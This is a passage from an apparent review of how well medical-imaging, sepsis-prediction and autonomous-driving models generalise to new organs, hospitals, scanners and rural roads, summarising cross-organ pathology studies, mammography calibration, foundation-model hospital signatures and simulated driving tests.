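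The classification and segmentation results also differ on how easy breast slides are. Nearly every classifier did well on them, but the four segmentation models not trained on breast slides averaged only about 5.6. This is probably because the tasks differ. A classifier can label a patch as tumour from a few obviously abnormal nuclei, whereas a segmentation model has to find the edge of every tumour structure, which is hard where the cancer cells are scattered through the stroma. The classification results are therefore more relevant to a hospital that only wants suspicious slides flagged, while the segmentation scores are more relevant to one that wants to measure the extent of a tumour.

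A much smaller experiment also suggests that a model performs worse when it moves from prostate to breast. Fenner, Sevim and colleagues (2025), in *MiroSCOPE*, trained a model to outline the structures in prostate tissue, including glands, nerves and blood vessels. Its Dice coefficient was 0.91 on prostate images and 0.68 on a breast image, rising to 0.77 after further training on one annotated breast slide. The test used only that one breast image, chosen to show a similar type of cancer to the training slide, and didn't require the model to tell tumour from healthy tissue. These results are therefore only a rough indication, but they suggest that even outlining gets worse on breast tissue and that a little breast data helps.

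### Chosen regions and surgical specimens

For each slide, a pathologist placed a rectangle of about 3.1 by 2.5 millimetres over a representative area of tumour. The segmentation models processed only that area, so they never had to find a tumour on their own. A hospital's detector has to search the whole slide, including folds, inflammation and benign glands, and most of the slides it receives may contain no cancer.

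Bedau and colleagues also placed a similar rectangle over benign tissue where a slide had any, and collected 3,296 of these regions. They reviewed the results but did not score them numerically. They counted a well-outlined benign structure as useful even if the model had marked it as tumour, because they wanted to speed up the annotation of new training data, and an expert can correct the label later. In diagnosis, the same output would be a false alarm. The study therefore gives no false-alarm rate for the prostate model on benign breast tissue, which the hospital would need to know.

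The specimens also differ from a hospital's biopsies. TCGA consists mainly of surgical tissue, and a slide of it can be mostly tumour. A needle biopsy is a thin core that may contain only a small focus of cancer. This difference matters for any method that scores a slide by its share of tumour patches, as Noorbakhsh and colleagues did. On cancers they had trained on, their classifiers flagged about 90% of tumour patches and 14% of normal ones. Both rates are approximate because of the slide labels, but they are good enough for an illustration.

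Such a classifier would flag about 75% of the patches on a surgical slide where 80% contain tumour, and 14% on a normal slide. On a biopsy where 5% of patches contain tumour, it would flag about 18%. Many normal slides would exceed 18% by chance, because the share of flagged patches varies from slide to slide. The classifier could therefore separate surgical slides with tumour from normal slides almost perfectly and still miss small cancers in biopsies. This problem arises even within one organ, and moving from prostate to breast would add to it.

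Tissue preparation is another possible confounder. Laboratories either freeze tissue, which is quick but distorts the cells, or fix it in formalin and embed it in paraffin wax, which is standard for diagnosis. Noorbakhsh and colleagues used only frozen slides for their tumour classifiers because TCGA has too few fixed slides of normal tissue. But a hospital would normally run the detector on fixed tissue.

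Menon and colleagues describe their 9,792 slides, from 11 cancers, as fixed. But when Bedau and colleagues downloaded every available slide that was not frozen, for the same cancers and many more, they had only 7,706 usable ones. Menon's 2022 set may therefore have included frozen slides. If its normal slides were more often frozen than its cancer slides, a model could have scored well in many organs partly by recognising the preparation. The preparation could not have been the only cue, since the prostate model did so badly on chromophobe kidney cancer.

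Using one archive helps researchers by limiting differences unrelated to the organ. For example, most of the slides in the 2026 study came from one manufacturer's scanners. But a hospital that moves a detector to another organ may also have a different scanner and staining routine, so the detector could lose more accuracy than these studies suggest.

### What a breast diagnosis needs

Pathologists sort breast biopsies into more categories than tumour and normal. In *A semi-supervised learning approach with consistency regularization for tumor histopathological images analysis*, Jiang, Sui and colleagues (2023) used a public set of 400 breast images, with 100 each of normal tissue, benign abnormality, carcinoma in situ and invasive carcinoma. Carcinoma in situ is still confined to the ducts or lobules where it arose, while invasive carcinoma has spread into the surrounding tissue.

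A model with only "tumour" and "normal" as outputs has to label a benign abnormality as either cancer or normal tissue. It also can't distinguish in situ from invasive carcinomas, although treatment depends on the difference. Even a model built for the four groups makes mistakes. The best model that Jiang and colleagues tested classified 72 of 80 test images correctly, or 90%, with a margin of error of 6.6 percentage points. It recognised 19 of the 20 invasive carcinomas but only 17 of the 20 benign abnormalities.

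A prostate detector seems most likely to raise false alarms on the benign group. In sclerosing adenosis, for instance, scar-like tissue compresses and distorts an overgrowth of small glands. This is harmless, but crowded small glands are also a typical sign of prostate cancer. Fibroadenomas, which are common benign breast lumps, have no counterpart in the prostate. The normal slides in TCGA come largely from healthy tissue next to a tumour, so they contain such lesions only by chance. An AUC of 0.97 against these slides measures how well a model tells cancer from healthy tissue, which is easier than telling cancer from something that resembles it.

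Atypical lesions are harder still. In atypical ductal hyperplasia, the cells have some features of carcinoma in situ, but too few, or over too small an area, for that diagnosis. Pathologists often disagree about these cases. None of the three cross-organ studies has a category for atypical lesions, so their results don't show how a prostate detector would classify them.

Lobular carcinoma presents the opposite risk, a missed cancer. Its cells look fairly ordinary and spread singly or in thin lines instead of forming glands. A model that has learned to look for abnormal glands would probably do worse on it, though Bedau and colleagues give no separate score for the prostate model on lobular carcinoma. For the breast segmentation model, pathologists marked such tumours cell by cell. This also helped with stomach cancer, where the model scored between 7 and 9 on 78 tumours with a similar growth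 pattern.

High-grade prostate cancer can also grow as single cells, so a prostate model's training data may include similar patterns, but the model needs enough examples to learn them. In the dataset Fenner and colleagues assembled, the highest grades of prostate cancer were rare or absent, and the model's accuracy on them was close to chance.

A prostate model's labels can also be meaningless in the breast. Fenner and colleagues used 17 labels for prostate tissue, several of them based on the Gleason system, which grades prostate cancer by the arrangement of its glands. Pathologists don't use the Gleason system for breast cancer, so even if the model outlined a breast tumour accurately, the label "Gleason pattern 3" would be useless in a breast report. The team had to write new labels for the breast, and included none for fibroadenoma because its two breast samples didn't contain one.

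The version with the new labels, which started from the prostate model and was trained on one breast slide, classified 49.7% of structures correctly. It recognised all the carcinoma in situ in its test image but mislabelled many other structures as solid tumour, which was over-represented in the training slide. Collecting enough examples for each new label takes much longer than adding the label.

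### From MRI to mammography

The cross-organ results apply when the organ changes but the type of imaging stays the same. Slides from both organs show stained cells, so some of what a model learns from one organ can apply to the other.

Moving a model from prostate MRI to mammography would change the type of imaging as well as the organ. The brightness of an MRI scan depends on how hydrogen in the tissue responds to magnetic fields, and the scan is a stack of slices, often repeated with different settings. The brightness of a mammogram depends on how much of an X-ray beam the tissue absorbs, and the whole compressed breast appears in one flat image. Neither shows individual nuclei. A prostate MRI model might not accept a mammogram as input, and if someone converted the file, the link the model had learned between brightness and disease would no longer apply. Good cross-organ scores on slides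 are therefore no evidence that this move would work.

### Detectors built for many organs

Developers can avoid part of the problem by including many organs in the training data. In pathology, they increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data whose features can serve many tasks. Virchow, released in 2024, is one example. The foundation model turns each patch of a slide into a list of numbers, and developers train a smaller model on those numbers to detect cancer or identify its type. The smaller model still needs labelled examples, but often fewer than a model trained from scratch.

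Bedau and colleagues are sceptical that this is enough for detailed work. Virchow and similar models take patches of 224 by 224 pixels, and predictions for individual pixels become less reliable within about 64 pixels of the edge. By that estimate, only the central 96 by 96 pixels, or 18% of the patch, are fully reliable. This affects outlining much more than flagging a whole slide.

The same team also reports that, in its earlier work on lung cancer, classifiers built on foundation models lost accuracy on biopsies and sometimes gave weight to irrelevant tissue such as cartilage. The team develops the competing kind of model, which learns from detailed annotations, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Its concern about biopsies is still directly relevant to the hospital's case.

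A model trained on a narrower set of slides can also work well on other cancers if the cancers in that set are varied enough. The lung model was trained on both adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which arises from flat, scale-like cells. It scored 8 or more on 11 of the 19 cancers from other organs. It had the best overall average, but it scored 7.5 on breast cancer and could not replace a model trained on breast slides.

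A team that wants to build a breast detector but has only a model for another organ can still use that model to save work. Bedau and colleagues propose using it to draw rough outlines on slides of the new cancer, having experts correct them, and then training a new model on the corrected slides. They estimate that this could cut development time from 12–18 months to less than a week. The estimate is based on an earlier project that moved from colorectal tumours to lymph nodes containing the same cancer, a smaller step than moving from prostate to breast. It also excludes clinical validation, which they say takes at least one to two years per model.

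Unlabelled slides from the new organ can also help. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on labelled slides of one cancer together with unlabelled slides of others. They used the model's high-confidence predictions on unlabelled patches as provisional labels, then trained it further on altered versions of those patches. This raised the AUC for most pairings of the 11 cancers they studied, which did not include prostate cancer. The method could also reinforce mistakes, because if the model classified a benign breast lesion as cancer with high confidence, it would then be trained on that error.

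An average across organs is not enough to judge any of these detectors. The lung model averages 7.9 over 21 cancers, but scores 9.2 on ovarian cancer and 5.2 on clear-cell kidney cancer. A hospital considering a detector for many organs would need its results for breast alone, on biopsies that include benign and atypical lesions. Bedau and colleagues likewise advise validating each new pairing of model and cancer rather than assuming from their results that it will work.

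## How much do medical models lose when the organ stays the same?

When a model is used in a new setting on the same organ, it may lose almost no accuracy or nearly half its sensitivity. The two settings can differ in the specimens, the scanner, the patients and how the laboratory prepares tissue, and some of these differences matter much more than others.

### Biopsies and surgical specimens

Pathologists usually diagnose prostate cancer from needle biopsies. If a surgeon then removes the prostate, pathologists examine slides of that too. Both kinds of slide show prostate tissue under the same stain, so one detector might handle both. To test this, Flannery, Sandler and colleagues (2024) trained one model on biopsies, one on surgical specimens and one on both in *Stress testing deep learning models for prostate cancer detection on biopsies*.

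The slides came from 50 biopsy patients and 100 surgical patients at the University of Pennsylvania. The team used 80% of each group for training and the rest for testing. They cut the slides into small square tiles and labeled a tile cancerous if pathologists had marked more than 30% of it as cancer. The table gives the results at 5x magnification.

| Trained on | Tested on | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
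|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biopsies | Biopsies | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Biopsies | Surgical specimens | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Surgical specimens | Surgical specimens | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Surgical specimens | Biopsies | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Both | Biopsies | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Both | Surgical specimens | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The biopsy model missed about half of the cancer tiles in surgical specimens. The surgical model caught 94% of the cancer tiles in biopsies but also flagged 77% of the benign ones, so its specificity fell from 0.94 on surgical specimens to 0.23 on biopsies. That drop overstates the effect of the mismatch, because biopsies seem to be harder in general. Even the biopsy model had a specificity of only 0.68 on them, so it is fairer to compare 0.23 with 0.68.

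Moving the decision threshold would recover only part of the loss, because each model also separates cancer from benign tiles less well on the other type of specimen. If the scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier worked example, the biopsy model's average scores for cancer and benign tiles are 1.9 standard deviations apart on biopsies and 1.3 on surgical specimens. For the surgical model, the gap shrinks from 2.6 on surgical specimens to 0.8 on biopsies.

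The F1 scores are harder to interpret because the two models' results imply different shares of tiles with cancer, even though both models were tested on the same biopsies. The biopsy model's F1, sensitivity and specificity are consistent only if about 85% of the tiles contain cancer, and the surgical model's only if about a third do. The way the team averaged the scores may explain the mismatch. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share of tiles with cancer, so they are safer to compare.

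Flannery and colleagues tried to rule out differences in stain and scanner as causes. All the training slides came from one institution and one type of scanner. During training, the team randomly varied colour, brightness and contrast. They also recoloured tiles to match a reference tile, which was equally likely to come from a biopsy or a surgical specimen. Three other network designs gave the same pattern of results.

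The most likely remaining explanation is the shape of the glands. A biopsy needle is about 1 mm wide, so a biopsy may not contain the largest glands whole, and the needle can cut or deform others. Pathologists who reviewed the errors found that the biopsy model often classified large cancerous glands as benign. On biopsies, the surgical model classified most glands with a visible central opening as cancerous, whether or not they were, and performed poorly on small closed ones. The team had no outlines of individual glands to measure their size, and presents this explanation as a hypothesis.

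The biopsy model performed much better after a change of hospital than after a change of specimen type. Its average AUC per slide was 0.70 on both the Pennsylvania biopsies and biopsies from a clinical trial at several institutions. On Pennsylvania's surgical specimens it was 0.48, no better than guessing. Only 28 of the trial's patients had the annotations needed to calculate AUC. But two pathologists compared the outputs on a larger sample of trial slides without knowing which model had produced which, and they preferred the biopsy model to the surgical one on 77% of them.

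An AUC of 0.70 is still weak, and the surgical model reached only 0.66 on its own kind of slide. The training sets were small, at 40 biopsies and 80 surgical specimens, and the biopsy results in the table come from about ten slides. A commercial detector trained on thousands of slides might lose less. Still, the study gives laboratories good reason to take seriously an intended-use limit like Galen's, which covers only needle biopsies.

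Training on both kinds of slide did not solve the problem. The combined model matched the surgical model on surgical specimens, but its specificity on biopsies was only 0.41. (The paper's discussion describes its sensitivity on biopsies as poor, but the results show that the weakness was specificity.) Surgical slides outnumbered biopsies two to one in the training data and hold more tissue, so the combined model probably learned mostly from surgical tiles.

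### Cutoffs in mammography

Before a screening programme uses a cancer detector, someone has to choose its cutoff. This step, called calibration, usually involves running the detector on a sample of past mammograms. The cutoff gives the intended balance of detected cancers and false alarms only if the sample comes from women similar to those the programme will screen.

Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, measured what happens when it doesn't. They deliberately assembled unrepresentative calibration samples from past screening data, used them to set the cutoff, and calculated how far the cancer detection rate moved. The mismatches covered these differences, among others:

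| Mismatch between the calibration sample and the women screened | Change in cancer detection rate |
|---|---:|
| Manufacturer of the mammography machine | −32% to +33% |
| Age | −0.2% to +27% |
| Year of the images, between healthy women and women with cancer | −3% to +19% |
| Breast density | +1% to +16% |

If the right cutoff would find 60 cancers among 10,000 women, a 32% drop would reduce that to 41, and 19 women with cancer would get a negative result. A 33% rise would bring the number found to 80, but with more false alarms, and a programme with too few radiologists to review them might have to stop using the detector.

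These are simulations, and a careful programme would try to avoid such samples. The manufacturer result is still worrying because a hospital can easily create that mismatch by accident, for example by replacing its machines and keeping the old cutoff.

### A commercial detector on 163,449 exams

A test of a commercial product suggests that a similar problem can arise in practice. Lunit, a South Korean company, sells a detector for digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 163,449 screening exams from four US hospitals in the Emory network. The table compares the paper's results with those of the study behind the product's FDA clearance.

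| Study | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FDA clearance | 0.93 | 86% | 84% | 84% |
| Emory | 0.91 | 73% | 93% | 8% |

The sharp drop in PPV is mostly due to label shift. For the clearance study's figures to be consistent, about half of its exams must have shown cancer, compared with 0.84% at Emory. The drop in sensitivity matters more, because the detector missed 27% of the cancers instead of 14%.

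However, the product's ability to tell cancers from other exams had barely changed. Specificity rose as sensitivity fell, and under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the average scores for the two groups are about 2.1 standard deviations apart in both studies. This suggests that the standard cutoff was effectively stricter at Emory than in the clearance study. A lower cutoff might have restored much of the lost sensitivity, but with more false alarms.

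The detector's performance also varied widely with the type of cancer and the density of the breast. It found 83% of invasive cancers but only 55% of non-invasive ones. Its AUC was 0.93 when the exam showed a mass and 0.80 when it showed calcifications, the small mineral deposits that are often the only visible sign of a non-invasive cancer. The AUC was 0.95 for the least dense breasts and 0.87 for the densest, though the densest group included only 51 cancers.

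Non-invasive cancers made up 33% of the cancers at Emory and 22% of those in Lunit's training data. If Emory had had the same mix as the training data, the detector's overall sensitivity there would have been about 77%, still well below 86%. If the mix in the clearance study was also similar to the training data, the difference in cancer types explains only part of the gap.

The sensitivity figures count only cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Another 105 women had a normal screening result but were diagnosed with cancer within 12 months, and the detector flagged 33 of their exams. Brown-Mulry and colleagues left these women out of the main figures because some of the cancers may not have been visible at screening. The study received funding from Lunit, which employs three of its authors. Since 99.8% of the exams came from Hologic machines, the results don't show how the detector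 would perform on another manufacturer's machines, where Schurz and colleagues found the largest shifts.

### Hospital signatures in pathology slides

Laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue, and a network can learn to recognise these differences. Foundation models make this problem more serious because many detectors may use the same model's features. If those features encode which hospital a slide came from, every detector built on them can use the hospital as a shortcut.

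de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 image patches from five medical centres and five kinds of cancer. A simple classifier that used the features of a model called Phikon-v2 identified the medical centre for 99.3% of patches, but the cancer type for only 83%.

For each patch, they also found the 50 others with the most similar features under each model, then compared how many shared its cancer type with how many shared its medical centre. Cancer-type matches outnumbered centre matches only for Virchow2, by a ratio of 1.2. For Phikon-v2 the ratio was 0.74. When a classifier that relied on similar patches chose the wrong cancer type using Phikon-v2's features, the most similar patches of that wrong type came from the same centre as the misclassified patch in more than 95% of cases,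 compared with 20% expected by chance.

Larger tests have confirmed the result. In June 2026, BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, announced PathoROB, a public benchmark of about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. Its researchers and their partners tested 20 foundation models and could identify which hospital a patch came from with 88–98% accuracy, using the models' features. In one case, a detector confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the detector had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

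PathoROB scores each model with a robustness index, which considers only two kinds of similar patch:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of similar patches with the same diagnosis but from a different hospital, and OS is the number with a different diagnosis but from the same hospital. The index is 1 if all of these patches share the diagnosis and 0 if they all share the hospital.

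*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) reports a weakness in this index. On the Camelyon breast-cancer images, fewer than half of the patches had any SO or OS patches close enough to count, and the patches that did varied by model, so the index can rank two models using different patches. Grisi and colleagues instead searched outward from every patch until they found both SO and OS patches, then checked which kind was closer on average.

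By this measure, all 20 pathology models they tested had some Camelyon patches for which the hospital mattered at least as much as the diagnosis. The share ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. For comparison, they included a model pretrained on everyday photographs, and its features also predicted the hospital with 91% accuracy. The hospital's signature is evidently easy enough to see in the images that a model can pick it up without pathology training.

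A model's features can even reveal which slide an image patch came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, reports that the features of seven foundation models identified the slide with 81–90% accuracy.

### What the signature costs

A detector that could recognise which hospital a slide came from might not use that information to make a diagnosis. In *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much it affected accuracy by dividing the same slides into training and test sets in different ways. In the baseline, both sets came from the same hospitals. In another split, the test slides came from new hospitals. In a third, each hospital's training slides all had one diagnosis and its test slides all had the opposite one, so a detector that relied on recognising the hospital would get the answers wrong.

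The table shows the accuracy of detectors built on UNI, one of the three foundation models tested. The baselines differ slightly between the two columns because the reversed test needed a smaller set of slides.

| Task | Baseline → new hospitals | Baseline → reversed link |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lung cancer type | 94.8% → 93.3% | 94.3% → 79.6% |
| Kidney cancer type | 94.8% → 86.7% | 94.7% → 69.2% |
| Sarcoma type | 95.9% → 87.5% | 94.0% → 22.4% |
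| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | 68.8% → 50.1% | 67.0% → 29.2% |
| IDH1 mutation in brain tumours | 91.8% → 75.9% | 91.1% → 29.2% |

The reversed test is a deliberate worst case that no hospital is likely to face, but it shows what the detector relied on. The sarcoma task has two possible answers, and the detector's 22% accuracy was worse than guessing, so it had evidently learned more about the hospitals than about the tumours.

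The losses at new hospitals are closer to what a deployer might see. They range from 1.5 percentage points for lung cancer type to 19 for the TP53 mutation, where the detector performed at chance level. Losses seem largest on subtle tasks, perhaps because the tissue contains less evidence for a detector to use. The loss also depends on the foundation model. On the IDH1 task, a detector built on Prov-GigaPath lost 5 points and one built on Virchow lost 31. Patients also differ between hospitals, so the signature may not account for the whole loss.

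Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, also found that foundation-model features performed worse on outside data in three other collections of slides.

### Removing the signature

Standardising stain colours helps only partly. Using UNI's features, Lin and colleagues could identify which of 13 hospitals a breast cancer image came from with 67.5% accuracy before standardisation and 50% after. Guessing among 13 equally common hospitals would be right about 8% of the time.

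A more thorough remedy is to retrain the foundation model to ignore the signature. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes one method, which uses a public set of slides showing the same tissue under 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. Given a patch from one combination of stain and scanner, the model had to pick out the same piece of tissue among 900 patches from another combination. Because all 900 shared the same stain and scanner, the model had to rely on the tissue to find the match.

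The method raised the robustness index of all seven models the team tried. Phikon-v2 improved most, from 0.47 to 0.84, while Virchow2 rose from 0.86 to 0.91. Average classification accuracy on the benchmark's patches hardly changed, and all seven models did better on a separate set of 38 slide-classification tasks. But the team used the same benchmark to choose which version of each retrained model to keep, so the reported robustness scores are probably somewhat too high. For several models, the predicted probabilities also became less reliable, which matters for any detector with a fixed cutoff.

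*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applied another retraining procedure to ten models. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, the procedure also improved robustness and overall performance, but the preprint describing it gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the work.

### The Epic sepsis model

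Models that use patient records instead of images can also perform very differently between hospitals. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model in 2018 that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

An external validation in 2021 and several later ones found that the Epic sepsis model often did poorly at separating patients with sepsis from those without it. One of these, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), tested it in two county emergency departments. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs across external tests from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is fairly good.

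One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so its predictions could partly reflect their judgement. This predictor would be less useful in a hospital where doctors order antibiotics at a different stage, and it gives little early warning in any hospital.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare both on the same patients. Across the four systems, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92.

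Even after local retraining, hospitals needed different cutoffs. The cutoff needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory. Using Emory's cutoff at Michigan would have missed more cases, while using Michigan's at Emory would have caused more false alarms. Even with site-specific cutoffs, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The AUCs also leave out some patients. The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. All four systems had retrained the model before using it, so the study can't show how the new version would perform at a hospital that installs it as supplied. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

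### Models that held up

Some models lost little in a new setting, and several of them, including Lunit's tomosynthesis detector, had varied training data. Black patients made up only 4% of the detector's training data but 46% of the exams at Emory. Its AUC was still 0.91 for Black patients and 0.92 for White patients, and Brown-Mulry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by race or age. The training data included about 160,000 exams from two countries, half of them with benign findings. Training on many examples of harmless tissue that can resemble cancer may have helped.

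In pathology, BIFOLD reports that the most robust of the 20 models were large ones trained on more diverse data and those trained on both images and text reports. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) also concludes that the number of patients and the variety of tissue in the training data matter for later performance. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve foundation models with an older type of network. The foundation models were consistently more robust to realistic image disturbances and generalised better to dissimilar data, but the largest had no clear advantage over mid-sized ones such as Virchow2.

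Other results make it hard to say how much variety is enough. The foundation model Midnight-12k was trained only on slides from the TCGA archive, yet it had the best typical margin of the 20 models on two of Grisi and colleagues' three image sets and came seventh on the third, Camelyon. One of the two sets it led also came from TCGA, which may have given it an advantage there.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* found no consistent relation between the amount of training data and accuracy on new prostate slides. Of the seven models tested, the most accurate on new slides, at 59.7%, was trained specifically for prostate tissue. It also had the strongest slide signatures.

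## What happens to driving models trained in cities on rural roads?

A driving model trained in cities will probably do worse on rural roads, but few experiments have tested this directly. In one, networks trained on city images outlined unpaved roads in Brazil much less accurately than networks trained on local images. In another, a simulated car reached its destination on 99% of trips in its training town and 78% in a rural one. Most other studies test models moved from rural roads to cities or from one city to another, and their results don't necessarily apply to moves from cities to rural roads.

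The experiments also differ in how closely they resemble driving. Many compare a model's planned path with what a human driver did in a recording, which doesn't change in response to the model's plan. In a closed-loop simulation, the model steers the car, so a small mistake can put it in a position that the training data never covered. Tests on real roads include everything a simulator leaves out, but researchers can't repeat a real drive with only one condition changed.

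### How rural roads change the driving task

Many automated vehicles divide driving among several programs. Perception finds the road and the objects on it, localisation works out where the car is, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning chooses a path. An end-to-end model uses a single network to turn sensor data into a planned path, but it faces the same difficulties.

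The biggest change for perception is the lack of kerbs and painted lines. At the edge of a gravel road, packed earth may gradually give way to grass. Unpaved roads are the norm in some countries. Only 12.4% of Brazil's national road network is paved, according to *Visual-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (Alves Ferreira Neto, 2022).

A self-driving car usually works out its position by combining satellite positioning, motion sensors and a map. Trees can block satellite signals, and the detailed maps that some systems use, which record each lane and kerb, may not cover rural roads. A car can instead compare its surroundings with a recording of an earlier drive, but the countryside has fewer permanent landmarks. In the driving dataset *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), the suburban, industrial and urban routes always had buildings, signs or other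 structures in view, while the forest and farm routes ran largely on dirt or gravel, with mostly vegetation on either side. The farm recordings come from two days a month apart, and by the second day the plants and roadside machinery had changed enough to make it much harder for a car to work out its position.

Lanes, crossings and signals limit where people in a city are likely to go, which helps a model predict their movements. Rural roads have less of this structure. On a narrow road without lanes, two oncoming drivers have to work out who gives way, a tractor may turn into a field where there is no junction, and deer don't follow traffic rules. Training data from more places can help. In *DeepUrban* (2026), adding recordings from Munich to training data from Boston and Singapore reduced errors in predicted paths by 44% in the best case. All three places are cities, so this result doesn't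 show how much added data would help on rural roads.

Planning has to allow for higher speeds. In the Boreas data, speed limits generally stay at or below 60 km/h on the built-up routes and reach 80 km/h on the rural ones. The distance a car needs to stop is

stopping distance = vt + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs 31 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 52 metres from 80 km/h. If loose gravel cuts the deceleration to 4 m/s², stopping from 80 km/h takes 73 metres. A model that learned in city traffic may have had little practice at recognising hazards that far ahead.

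Other changes make driving easier, since rural roads have fewer pedestrians, parked cars and junctions, and fewer things that hide road users from each other. It isn't obvious in advance whether a model trained in cities gains more from the emptier scene than it loses from the missing markings.

### City-trained networks on unpaved roads

The most direct evidence comes from tests of perception alone, on recorded images. Alves Ferreira Neto took four networks trained on Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street images, and ran them on images from unpaved roads near Salvador in Brazil and from an off-road track built to resemble an open-pit mine. He compared them with nine networks he had designed and trained on 4,475 images from the same places. Each network had to label every pixel as road, car, person or background.

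He scored them by intersection over union (IoU), which compares the area X that a network marked with the area Y that people marked:

IoU = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

IoU runs from 0 to 1, like the Dice coefficient in the tumour studies, but is stricter. An IoU of 0.63 corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 0.77. The table gives IoU as a percentage for the city networks and for the best of the local ones.

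| Network | Road | Cars | People | Background | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best locally trained network | 96.5 | 78.7 | 75.9 | 96.8 | 87.0 |
| PSPNet (city) | 63.2 | 44.3 | 54.1 | 69.7 | 57.8 |
| DeepLab, Xception-65 (city) | 65.9 | 46.1 | 52.5 | 58.2 | 55.7 |
| DeepLab, Xception-71 (city) | 63.1 | 55.3 | 8.7 | 64.9 | 48.0 |
| DeepLab, MobileNetV2 (city) | 59.4 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 53.8 | 31.5 |

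Even the weakest local network had a mean of 80.7%, well above every city network. The four city networks were about equally poor at finding the road, but two still found people moderately well while the other two almost failed. This resembles underspecification, although the networks also differ in design.

The change of road is only one possible cause of the gap. The local networks also trained on images from the same cameras and places as the test images. The people who label the images must decide where "road" ends when a track fades into sand, and a city network has had no chance to learn their convention. The low scores for cars and people suggest that something besides the road surface mattered, because a person looks much the same on gravel as on asphalt. The comparison also measures how far the city networks fell short of local ones, not how much accuracy they lost by leaving the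 city. Since the city networks date from 2017 and 2018, newer ones might do considerably better.

Local training didn't solve every problem either. On the off-road track, the best local network had a mean IoU of 87.1% by day and 85.4% at night, but 65.7% at night with dust in the air. On the unpaved roads, it had 75.5% in dry daylight and 60.3% in rain. The training set included images from all these conditions, so an operator who collects rural data only on fine days would probably see larger losses.

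### A simulated drive in a rural town

In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) trained a complete driving policy, which chooses the steering, throttle and brake at each moment, rather than a model that only labels pixels. They trained it only in Town05, one of several towns built into the CARLA driving simulator. They then tested it on 100 trips of 100 to 150 metres in each of eight towns, including Town07, which other researchers use as a rural environment.

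The policy reached its destination on 99% of trips in Town05 and 78% in Town07. The Town07 figure is based on 100 trips, so chance alone could move it by about 8 points in either direction. The simulation contained no other traffic, and all 22 failures in Town07 were collisions with fixed objects. The car's average distance from the planned route was 0.19 metres in Town05 and 0.34 metres in Town07.

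Success in the other six unfamiliar towns averaged 89%, ranging from 68% in Town04 to 98%. Town04 was harder than the rural town, so a general difficulty with new layouts explains the result about as well as a difficulty with rural roads does. Saleem and Kim didn't measure how much the layouts differ and don't claim to know the cause.

Their policy also had help that a real car might lack, because it received the coordinates of the next ten points on its route and its distance from that route. It used no camera. It did have LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, but a version trained without it still succeeded on 98% of trips in Town05. Missing lane markings and confusing vegetation could hardly have affected such a policy, so the experiment tests little beyond the shape of the roads and the objects beside them. Success also meant only reaching the destination, and even in its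 home town the policy drove through 71 of the 176 red lights it met.

### One to three changes at a time

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, separated the rural-urban difference from other changes that often accompany it. They described each driving environment by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained policies mainly on rural roads with cars on dry summer days, then changed one, two or three factors. Their headline result is for a move from rural roads to cities, whereas a city operator would be moving to rural roads.

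The tests ran in closed loop in VISTA, a simulator that builds realistic camera views from recordings of real drives. Each condition had 100 runs of 200 steps, and a run succeeded if the simulator didn't stop it early. At 30 steps per second, a run lasts less than seven seconds, so a policy that succeeds on 90% of them is still far from ready for a real road.

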